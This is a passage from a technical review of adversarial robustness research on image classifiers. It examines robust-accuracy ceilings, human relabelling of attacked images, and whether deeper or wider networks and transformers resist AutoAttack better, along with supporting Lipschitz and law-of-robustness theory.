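If the network and the dataset both grew without limit, the first two terms of Bartoldson and colleagues' law would vanish, leaving only $E'$. With perfect generated images, this remaining loss is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator they used, it is 0.56, which corresponds to about 84%. The maximum robust accuracy therefore depends more on the image generator than on the network's design.

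These numbers are much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. No network in the study exceeded 74%, so the 90% figure extrapolates both the law and the straight-line conversion 16 points beyond the results. It also assumes a perfect generator, which doesn't exist. One alternative form of the law puts the remaining loss for perfect images at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%.

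Approaching the ceiling by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute used for WRN-94-16, and would occupy 25,000 modern AI chips for about 3,000 years.

### Do the attacked images still show their label?

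A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the labelled object. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which WRN-94-16 had failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and later the unaltered version, marking each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

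The human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that WRN-94-16 had classified correctly under attack. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. The rest were too unclear to recognize. Without the invalid images, WRN-94-16's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

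This is good evidence that a limit of 8/255 sometimes lets an attacker change what a picture shows, contrary to the test's assumption. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%, because there were only three raters, all from one research group and with little training for the task. They also made mistakes on more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause at least 3 of the 9.5 points by which they fell short of perfect accuracy.

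Other features of the study may make the human estimate too high. The raters did not see the remaining 7,371 images, some of which might also have confused them. AutoAttack also searched for changes that would fool WRN-94-16, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool a robust network deceived people more often than images made to fool an ordinary one. If networks become more robust, attacks on them may produce more invalid images, which could lower the ceiling.

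An informal demonstration supports the same conclusion. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that people at a lecture looked at images altered by at most 8/255 and agreed with the attacker's target class. However, they could choose from only a few classes, which makes agreement more likely.

Invalid images explain only part of the remaining gap. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including ones that look like noise to people, and estimated how many independent directions they vary in. The estimate for an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20.

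If a set of images extends in nearly every direction, a small change to almost any picture is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found higher robust accuracy where the set extended in fewer directions. But even for the most robust networks, the number of directions was far from the number for real photographs. A network can therefore come fairly close to people on slightly altered test images and still differ greatly from them on images in general.

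### Tests on transformers and other datasets

The next large improvement came from switching from WideResNets to vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained two transformers on 50 million generated images. One was ViT-B/2, which Huang and colleagues also used, and the other was ViT-L/2, a larger version comparable in size to WRN-70-16.

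| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The runs in the second and third rows took about the same time to train, because each training step of ViT-L/2 takes 3.25 times as long as one of ViT-B/2, but the smaller network trained for three times as many passes. Longer training helped 0.35 points more than the larger network did. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' advice to train smaller networks on more images, although here the extra passes mostly reused the same images.

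ViT-L/2, in the last row, has 1.26 points higher robust accuracy than WRN-94-16, and its clean accuracy is also higher. Both networks processed about 500 million training images, counting repeats, but ViT-L/2 used far fewer distinct images. Wu and colleagues compared their result only with the earlier record of 71.07%, and RobustBench did not list it in April 2026. Their different optimizer raised WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 points, so it can't explain the transformers' lead. The levelling off in Wide ResNets is therefore partly specific to that design, and WRN-94-16's 73.71% was not the limit for a network of this size. ViT-L/2 is still well below the predicted ceiling of 84% for similar images.

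Less is known about how far these results apply to larger images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, which they credited to both larger networks and more generated images (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*). That score isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 results because the images and classes differ.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models from ResNet-50 to the very large DINOv2-G and found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. Its tests used random changes, masks, added objects and corrupted images, none of which were tailored to the network being tested. Such changes are much easier to resist than AutoAttack, so the steady improvement doesn't contradict the slowdown on CIFAR-10.

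## Do other experiments also favour depth over width?

Later experiments favour networks that are deeper and narrower than the usual Wide ResNets, but only up to a point. Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 varied the depth and width of adversarially trained networks, but they also moved capacity between the networks' three stages or redesigned their blocks. These other changes account for much of the improvement the studies report.

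### Capacity in the last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage, and varied the number of blocks in each stage independently. They trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, keeping the width at 10. They used plain adversarial training with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 alone and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

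Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed in robustness by around 6 points depending on where their blocks were, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million. WRN-34-10 ranked 45th. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had 38 layers and 22 million parameters, about half WRN-34-10's parameter count.

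The best of 125 noisy results will look better than it is, but the same pattern appeared when only one stage changed. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages of WRN-34-10 lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

Narrowing the last stage worked slightly better than shortening it. Reducing its width from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to about 54%, which matched the best arrangement of blocks, and left the network with only 17 million parameters. Removing the last stage completely lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, and none of 25 combinations of the best depths and widths beat narrowing alone.

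The last stage of a Wide ResNet holds about three quarters of its weights, so whether researchers add blocks to every stage or widen every stage, most of the new parameters go where Huang, Wang and colleagues found them least useful. That may be one reason why robust accuracy rises so slowly with parameter count, but it doesn't favour either depth or width. In the matched pair from 2020, for example, the last stages of the two networks are almost the same size.

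They then widened their narrowed network while keeping its proportions. Going from 17 to 68 million parameters raised accuracy under PGD from 54.99% to only 55.35%. They compared the largest version, WRN-34-R (widths 20, 20 and 8), with WRN-34-12, which has the same depth and nearly as many parameters (66 million). Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R was more accurate by 0.85 points with plain adversarial training, 1.63 with TRADES, and 0.60 when training included 500,000 extra images.

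WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 have equal parameter counts, but WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion multiplications per image and WRN-34-12 only 9.6 billion. This is because WRN-34-R has more of its weights in the early stages, where each weight is applied at many more positions. Part of WRN-34-R's lead may therefore come from the extra computation.

A later study allows a fairer comparison by training WRN-34-R and the uniform WRN-46-14 with the same TRADES recipe. The two networks need almost the same computation, but WRN-34-R has 12 fewer layers and about half as many parameters. It still scored higher under AutoAttack, averaging 53.23% against 52.63% over three runs, so the placement of capacity can evidently matter more than 12 extra layers.

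### A search for the best ratio

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in each stage and another 512 with different widths. They used TRADES for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and tested the networks mainly with a 40-step attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that Kendall's rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. If we ignore ties, the deeper of two randomly chosen networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider one about 61%. They did not consider either correlation substantial, since networks that needed the same computation could differ greatly in robust accuracy. As in the 2021 study, the best networks had a small last stage. They settled on a ratio of 2 : 2 : 1 for the number of blocks in the three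 stages and 2 : 2.5 : 1 for their widths.

They then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation. Their measure is the share of depth,

$$r_D = \frac{D}{D + W}$$

where $D$ is the total number of blocks in the network and $W$ is the sum of the widening factors of its three stages. WRN-70-16 has 11 blocks and a widening factor of 16 in each stage, so its share is $33/(33+48) \approx 0.41$.

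Robust accuracy rose steadily as the share of depth increased from 0.3, peaked at about 0.7, and then fell rapidly. The peak was in about the same place at 5 billion and at 20 billion multiplications per image. This is stronger evidence for depth than comparing a single pair of networks would be, because it covers many shapes with the same amount of computation. When the proportions between stages stay the same, networks that use the same computation also have nearly the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the result.

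The number 0.7 has no deeper meaning. It comes from adding blocks to widening factors, and it would change if we counted layers instead of blocks. But the rule produces very different networks. For the same amount of computation as WRN-28-10, it gives stages of 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. With ordinary blocks, this network has 74 layers and is called WRN-A1. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it was more robust than WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation.

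Comparing WRN-A1 with WRN-34-R is more useful for judging depth, because both have a reduced last stage. WRN-A1 has 40 more layers and is much narrower. The two were about equally robust, but WRN-A1 used only about a quarter of the parameters and computation.

As the computing budget grows, the rule adds width as well as layers, keeping their ratio fixed. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the width, so doubling both takes eight times the computation. At 40 billion multiplications, close to the number WRN-70-16 uses, the rule gives 27, 28 and 13 blocks with widths of 10, 14 and 6. With ordinary blocks, that is 140 layers, twice as many as in WRN-70-16.

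### Block design and shape in RobustResNet

Huang, Lu and colleagues combined this rule with a new block to make four networks, RobustResNet-A1 to RobustResNet-A4. The ordinary block has two 3×3 convolutions. The new one reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, applies 3×3 convolutions to different groups of channels, and increases the number of channels again with another 1×1 convolution. It also uses squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel according to its average over the whole image, and adds an extra shortcut around this operation.

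Three of their results separate the effect of the block from the effect of the shape. All three networks need about 39 billion multiplications and were trained with the 100-pass recipe.

| Blocks | Shape | Parameters | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy, Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| New | WRN-70-16 | 270M | 60.48% | 57.78% |
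| New | RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 60.26% | 57.90% |

Changing the blocks raised accuracy by more than 3 points under both attacks. Changing the shape as well lowered accuracy by 0.22 points under one attack and raised it by 0.12 under the other, and both differences are within the range of noise. The deeper shape cut the number of parameters by almost half but didn't make this network more robust.

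Shape seems to matter more when the blocks are ordinary. Huang, Lu and colleagues attribute a gain of about 3 points under AutoAttack to the new block alone, about 2.5 to the new shape alone, and at least 3.5 to both together. The gains overlap, since they would otherwise add up to about 5.5 points.

One possible reason is that the new block already makes the network deeper. It divides the channels into groups and passes the output of each group's convolution to the next group, so part of the signal goes through several convolutions within one block. When Huang, Lu and colleagues added the parts of the block one at a time, this arrangement gave the largest gain, 1.41 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adding more blocks might therefore help less, though the study didn't test this explanation.

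Better training also reduced the advantage of the new networks. Their best-known result, 61.10% for RobustResNet-A4 against 60.07% for WRN-70-16, came from training with 400 passes, weight averaging and CutMix. The WRN-70-16 figure comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, so the two networks were not trained in the same experiment. The table shows the new network's lead under AutoAttack, in percentage points, for each kind of training.

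| Training | RobustResNet-A1 over WRN-28-10 | A4 over WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, CIFAR-10 only | 2.76 | 3.49 |
| 400 passes with weight averaging and CutMix, CIFAR-10 only | 1.89 | 1.03 |
| 500,000 extra real images | 0.90 | −0.09 |

The last figure compares 65.79%, which RobustBench lists for an A4 network from this study, with 65.88% for the WRN-70-16 of 2020. The leaderboard calls the first network "WideResNet-A4", a form of name the study uses for the new shape with ordinary blocks, so the entry may not be RobustResNet-A4. With either kind of block, the A4 network was about as robust as WRN-70-16 and had a little over half as many parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues reached a higher 66.56% with WRN-70-16 by training it with extra images and CutMix.

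The size of the lead also depends on the training loss. In the short training runs, RobustResNet-A4 led WRN-70-16 by 3.4 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack with TRADES and by 7.3 with plain adversarial training. The larger lead is partly due to a poor result for WRN-70-16, which scored 2.4 points below the smaller WRN-46-14.

### The ratio of width to depth

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that would also work for networks with more than three stages. They defined the width–depth ratio of a network with $n$ stages as

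$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage $i$, not the widening factor, and $D_i$ is the number of blocks in that stage. A lower ratio means a deeper and narrower network. They left out the last stage because of the earlier finding that reducing it improves robustness.

To find the best range of width-to-depth ratios, they sampled networks with three to six stages and about 26 million parameters. They trained them on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training and attacked them with ten-step PGD at three perturbation limits. Accuracy generally fell as the ratio rose, except near zero, where training became unstable. At all three limits, the most robust 10% of networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

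WRN-70-16 is far outside this range. Its first two stages have 11 blocks each, with 256 and 512 channels respectively, so its ratio is $(23.3 + 46.5)/2 \approx 34.9$. The table lists both measures for several networks.

| Network | Share of depth, $r_D$ | Width–depth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 0.17 | 120 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-46-15 | 0.32 | 51 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.48 | 26 |
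| WRN-82-8 | 0.62 | 15 |
| A4 shape with ordinary blocks | 0.69 | 11 |
| Recommended value | about 0.7 | 7.5 to 13.5 |

The two recommendations agree closely, although one comes from CIFAR-10 and the other from ImageNet. A network designed by the first rule also satisfies the second. Under both, WRN-46-15 should beat WRN-28-20, as it did in 2020, because it is closer to the recommended shape. All the uniform Wide ResNets in the table are too wide for their depth by both measures. However, WRN-82-8, which beat WRN-70-16 at the same training budget, is only just outside the recommended range.

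The clearest test of shape in this study is on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues rearranged ResNet-50, whose ratio is 32, to bring it into the recommended range while keeping its parameter count at about 26 million. Robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.80 points. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.15 points over repeated runs, so chance can't explain its gain. But the new arrangement also cut the last stage from three blocks to one, and based on the earlier studies, that change should help by itself.

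### The modified WRN-70-16

Whenever Peng and colleagues changed a network's shape on CIFAR-10, they also gave the initial convolution more channels, added squeeze-and-excitation to every block, and replaced ReLU with SiLU.

The modified WRN-70-16 is also much deeper than the 70 layers in its name. According to Peng and colleagues, it has 30, 31 and 10 blocks in its three stages, with 216, 432 and 864 channels. That gives about 146 layers, a widening factor of 13.5 and a width–depth ratio of 10.57. The modified network has the same 267 million parameters as the original, but by the arithmetic in the first section it needs about 1.6 times as much computation, because more of its blocks are in the early stages.

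The table shows what the modifications achieved under AutoAttack with generated training images. The last column, calculated in the same way, compares the computation that the modified and original networks need per image.

| Network | Generated images | Original | Modified | Gain | Computation, modified relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 | 1.9 times |
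| WRN-34-12 | 1 million | 62.83% | 65.71% | 2.88 | 1.7 times |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 | 1.6 times |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 | 1.6 times |

The gain was smaller for larger networks, and smaller still with more images. The first figure is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues had reached 63.35% with an unmodified WRN-28-10 and the same batch size, number of images and number of passes. The gain over that result is 1.76 points.

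The 0.38-point gain in the last row set a record on RobustBench in 2023, but it is weak evidence about shape because the other changes could easily account for it. When Peng and colleagues added only squeeze-and-excitation to WRN-22-10, with plain adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by 0.75 points. The gain in the last row also depends on the attack, and is 1.39 points under 20-step PGD.

A comparison with WRN-34-R is slightly more informative about depth, since both networks have a reduced last stage. The modified WRN-34-12 has about 90 layers at a width of 9, while WRN-34-R has 34 layers and a width of 20 in its first two stages. They have 67 and 68 million parameters, and the deeper network needs somewhat less computation. With plain adversarial training, the deeper network scored 51.78% under AutoAttack, against 50.03% for WRN-34-R. Depth may have contributed to this 1.75-point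 lead, but so may squeeze-and-excitation, SiLU and the wider initial convolution.

### Robust transformers

ViT-B/2, one of the transformers that overtook Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 in 2025, is shallower than WRN-70-16 and wider than most of that network's layers. It has only 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a small two-layer network, and 768 channels throughout. Wu and colleagues calculated that it needs 21.9 billion operations per image, compared with 38.8 billion for WRN-70-16. It was still slightly more robust after the same 2,000 passes. A network can therefore be more robust than WRN-70-16 without being deeper, at least if it replaces convolutions with attention.

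Part of this small lead comes from tuning. Wu and colleagues tried five values of the TRADES weight $\beta$ and reported the best, $\beta = 3$. With $\beta = 5$, the best value for Wide ResNets, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%, which cuts its lead from 0.62 points to 0.29.

The larger transformer also changes depth and width together. ViT-L/2 has 24 blocks instead of 12 and 1,024 channels instead of 768. The extra blocks double its size, and the extra channels multiply it by another 1.8. Its gain of 0.86 points after 2,000 passes could come from either change.

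Older transformer results on CIFAR-10 do isolate width. In each row below, the two transformers have the same number of blocks and differ mainly in the number of channels. Peng and colleagues collected these AutoAttack accuracies from earlier studies.

| Narrower transformer | Wider transformer | Parameters | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | XCiT-L12 | 26M to 104M | 56.14% to 57.58% | 1.44 |
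| DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 | 22M to 86M | 48.34% to 50.03% | 1.69 |
| Swin-S | Swin-B | 50M to 88M | 46.17% to 47.50% | 1.33 |

Width helped in all three cases, by 0.7 to 1.6 points per doubling of the parameter count. The results don't include deeper transformers of the same size, so they can't show whether extra blocks would have helped more. The rows are also not comparable with one another, because the training recipes differ and the XCiT networks used extra data.

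### Which results bear on depth

The table groups the main results by what they support. "Balance" means that robust accuracy is highest at a certain ratio of depth to width, and falls when a network is too deep for its width.

| Supports | Result | What the comparison held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More depth | Huang, Lu and colleagues: accuracy rises until the share of depth reaches about 0.7; WRN-70-16 is at 0.41 | Computation |
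| More depth | WRN-A1 matches WRN-34-R at about a quarter of the cost | Robust accuracy, approximately |
| More depth, or a smaller last stage | Peng and colleagues: rearranging ResNet-50 adds 3.28 points on ImageNet | Parameters |
| Balance | Huang, Lu and colleagues: accuracy falls rapidly above a share of 0.7 | Computation |
| Balance | Peng and colleagues: the best ratios are 7.5 to 13.5, and training is unstable near zero | Parameters, approximately |
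| Cannot separate them | Huang, Wang and colleagues: a smaller last stage improves robustness | The other two stages |
| Cannot separate them | WRN-34-R beats the deeper WRN-46-14 by 0.60 points | Computation, approximately |
| Cannot separate them | RobustResNet-A4 scores 61.10% and WRN-70-16 60.07% | Computation |
| Cannot separate them | With extra images, an A4 network scores 65.79% and WRN-70-16 65.88% | Computation, approximately |
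| Cannot separate them | The modified WRN-70-16 scores 71.07% and the original 70.69% | Parameters |
| Cannot separate them | ViT-B/2 scores 71.31% and WRN-70-16 70.69% | Number of generated images and passes |

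## Why might depth help, and when should it hurt?

The experiments favour some extra depth at a fixed size, but none shows why it would help. Most of the relevant theory is about how strongly a network's output reacts to a small change in its input, and much of it suggests that extra layers strengthen this reaction.

### How layers multiply a small change

A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

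$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output changes by at most $L$ times as much as its input. Suppose $f$ is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes, and the gap for some image is 2. A change of size 0.1 to the image can't alter the prediction unless $L$ is at least 20.

When layers follow one another, multiplying their constants gives a bound for the whole network. If each layer stretches a change by at most a factor of 1.2, three layers stretch it by at most $1.2^3 \approx 1.7$ and six by at most $1.2^6 \approx 3.0$.

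Width affects each layer's constant. A layer with $h$ inputs, $h$ outputs and independent random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$ can multiply the size of a change in its input by up to about $2\sigma\sqrt{h}$. With $\sigma = 0.06$, this factor is 1.2 for $h = 100$ and 2.4 for $h = 400$, so the bound for three layers rises from 1.7 to 13.8. Huang, Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for convolutional networks with random weights.

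The effect of width disappears if $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$, as it does under most common weight initializations. The effect of depth remains, but its size depends on the Lipschitz constants of the residual blocks. If the correction $F$ in a block has Lipschitz constant $s$, the block $x + F(x)$ has a constant of at most $1 + s$. With $s = 0.1$, the product of these bounds is 3.1 for the 12 blocks of WRN-28-10 and 23 for the 33 blocks of WRN-70-16. If $s$ is instead one divided by the number of blocks, the product stays below $e \approx 2.72$ at any depth.

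These are only upper bounds, and real networks are usually far below them. A network reaches the bound only if every layer stretches most in the direction in which the earlier layers changed their output most. Adversarial training also penalizes weights that amplify small changes. In the 2020 grid, the deepest and widest network was the most robust, so a growing bound is not good evidence against depth or width.

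### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

Measurements do show that wider networks can be less stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robustness into two requirements:

$$\text{robust images} = \text{correctly classified images} \cap \text{stable images}$$

An image is stable if no permitted change alters the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, but only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10.

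One study trained 34-layer Wide ResNets with widths of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 alone, using TRADES with six values of the penalty weight $\beta$ between 6 and 21. Each network was trained three times and attacked with 20-step PGD. Earlier researchers had chosen $\beta = 6$ on a small network and then used it for wider ones.

| Width | Clean, $\beta = 6$ | Stable, $\beta = 6$ | Robust, $\beta = 6$ | Best $\beta$ | Robust, best $\beta$ |
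|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At $\beta = 6$, the width-10 network had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest stability, and it was no more robust than the width-5 network. When each used its best $\beta$, the width-10 network was 0.82 points more robust. Tuning $\beta$ added 2.25 points at width 10 but only 0.20 at width 1.

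The fall in stability with width is less serious than it looks, because most of it comes from a drop in mistakes that the attacker cannot change. Subtracting the share of robust images from the share of stable ones gives the share that the network assigns the same wrong label whatever the attacker does. At $\beta = 6$, this share is 21.5% at width 1 and 13.1% at width 10. The narrowest network is the most stable only because it makes more of these mistakes. Even between widths 5 and 10, the drop in these mistakes accounts for about three quarters of the lost stability.

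The choice of weight matters even more for plain adversarial training, which the 2020 grid used. Wu, Chen and colleagues wrote its loss as

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)\Big]$$

so that $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary method. At $\beta = 1$, the network of width 10 was 0.75 points less robust than the one of width 5. With the best weights, it was 1.42 points more robust. Its best weight was 2, the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have helped further.

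But PGD is a fairly weak test. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran three other attacks on their TRADES networks, with $\beta$ set to 6, 12 or 18. The table gives width 10's lead over width 5, in points.

| Attack | Both at $\beta = 6$ | Each at its best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| FAB | 0.55 | 1.51 |
| Square Attack | 0.85 | 1.16 |

Under the other three attacks, the wider network was already ahead at $\beta = 6$, but using one fixed weight still understated the benefit of doubling the width by 0.3 to 1.0 points. That error is about as large as the matched pair's leads of 0.96 and 0.66 points.

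A fixed weight doesn't necessarily favour the deeper network, because it might need a larger weight too. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not vary depth, but they proved that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input grows no faster than $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the number of layers. The bound depends on width and depth in the same way. The proof covers fully connected networks that are extremely wide for their depth and whose weights stay close to their starting values. In measurements on Wide ResNets during training, wider networks generally had larger gradients.

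Tuning $\beta$ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a way to set it automatically. They tune $\beta$ on a very narrow network and record the ratio of its clean loss to its robustness penalty. While training a wider network, they keep adjusting $\beta$ to hold that ratio. For WRN-34-10, this gave a $\beta$ of 16.4 in 50 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for trying six values.

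With this method and 500,000 extra images, WRN-28-10 reached 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and WRN-28-20 reached 61.84%. The gain is about 0.9 points per doubling of the parameter count, the same as the average gain from width in the 2020 grid with extra data. Adjusting the penalty therefore doesn't seem to make width much more valuable than it was in the grid, at least in that setting.

### Theory that counts against depth

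Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found that depth can help or hurt depending on how large the weights are at the start of training. They studied average sensitivity, which is how much a network's output changes, to a first approximation, when a small random change is made to the input. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers of width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, they proved that average sensitivity is at most proportional to

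$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

This applies to He initialization, a common method that gives the weights a variance of $2/m$. Here $L$ is the number of layers, not a Lipschitz constant.

The formula depends mainly on how $m$ compares with $L^3$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the expression is about 0.06 for 5 layers of width 1,000 and 6.7 for 10 layers of that width. Widening the 10-layer network to 10,000 brings it back to 0.06. These values leave out an unknown constant factor, but extra depth clearly hurts in this theory unless the network also becomes much wider.

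LeCun initialization halves the variance of the weights to $1/m$, which multiplies the bound by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{L-2}$. Ten extra layers divide this factor by 32, so depth appears to help a great deal. But the ReLU activation removes about half of the signal's energy in each layer, and LeCun initialization doesn't compensate. The whole output therefore shrinks, including the gaps between class scores, so lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily make predictions more stable. Zhu and colleagues also point out that deep networks are hard to train with this initialization.

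Their experiments on fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers agreed with the theory. Average sensitivity rose with depth under He initialization and fell under LeCun initialization.

There are several reasons to doubt that these results describe robust Wide ResNets:

- The theory covers fully connected layers with no shortcuts or normalization, and Wide ResNets have both.
- For deep networks, it assumes "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. Adversarial training has to change the network enough to remove its initial weaknesses.
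- It averages over random changes, but an attacker looks for the worst one. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs, the worst change of a given Euclidean length has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

The predicted harm also depends on the method of proof. Zhu and colleagues compare their bound with two earlier ones for the same kind of network. One earlier bound grows exponentially with depth and the other roughly with depth squared, while theirs grows at most with depth to the power of 1.5. Part of the apparent harm therefore comes from loose estimates.

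### A law about parameter count

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. Their law of robustness applies when the labels contain some noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow. The network's Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

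where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the data and $p$ the number of parameters. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise.

The law assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. Under this assumption, a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

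For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This is close to the parameter counts of WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15, but the match probably means little, because Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much lower than the number of pixel values, since real images vary in far fewer ways. If $d$ were 20, $nd$ would be one million, and every network in the 2020 grid would already be much larger. The law would then not explain why robustness keeps improving from 36 to 267 million parameters.

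The law and the experiments also differ in other ways. The law concerns the fit to the training data and measures changes to the input by their Euclidean size, while the experiments measure test accuracy when each colour value can change only by a limited amount. Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law's conclusion might not hold if early stopping ends training before the network fits the noise, and the 2020 grid used early stopping.

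The factor $d$ in the bound depends on assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption, but the bound weakens to about $\sqrt{n/p}$. On CIFAR-10, the weaker bound would require only about 50,000 parameters for a small Lipschitz constant.

The universal law of robustness gives a minimum size for a robust network, but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be robust. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites a type of model that remains non-robust however many parameters it has. This fits the finding of Huang, Wang and colleagues that networks with about 20 million parameters can differ by 6 points in robust accuracy. The law can't explain such differences because it takes into account the number of parameters but not where they are in the network.

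One version of the law does depend on depth, because Bubeck and Sellke's general method gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of about $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$ for networks with $D$ layers. This would favour depth, since a deeper network of the same size could fit the data more smoothly, but the factor $D$ appears only because the proof allows the product of the layers' constants to grow exponentially with depth. If that product stays moderate, the factor nearly disappears. Bubeck and Sellke know of no deep network that achieves the lower value, and they leave the role of depth open.

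Peter extends the law to data with weaker concentration, uneven mixtures of data, several outputs and dependent examples. These extensions don't settle whether depth or width is better, because the law still depends on network size mainly through the parameter count.

### What extra blocks add to a residual network

Theory specific to residual networks offers more reasons to expect a benefit from depth, though none of it covers adversarial training. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, treat such a network as a combination of many shallower ones. With two blocks, the output is approximately

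$$z + F_1(z) + F_2(z) + F_2'(z)F_1(z)$$

where $F_2'$ is the derivative of $F_2$. The four terms correspond to four paths: through neither block, through one of them, or through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so WRN-28-20 has 4,096 with its 12 blocks and WRN-46-15 has about 2.1 million with its 21.

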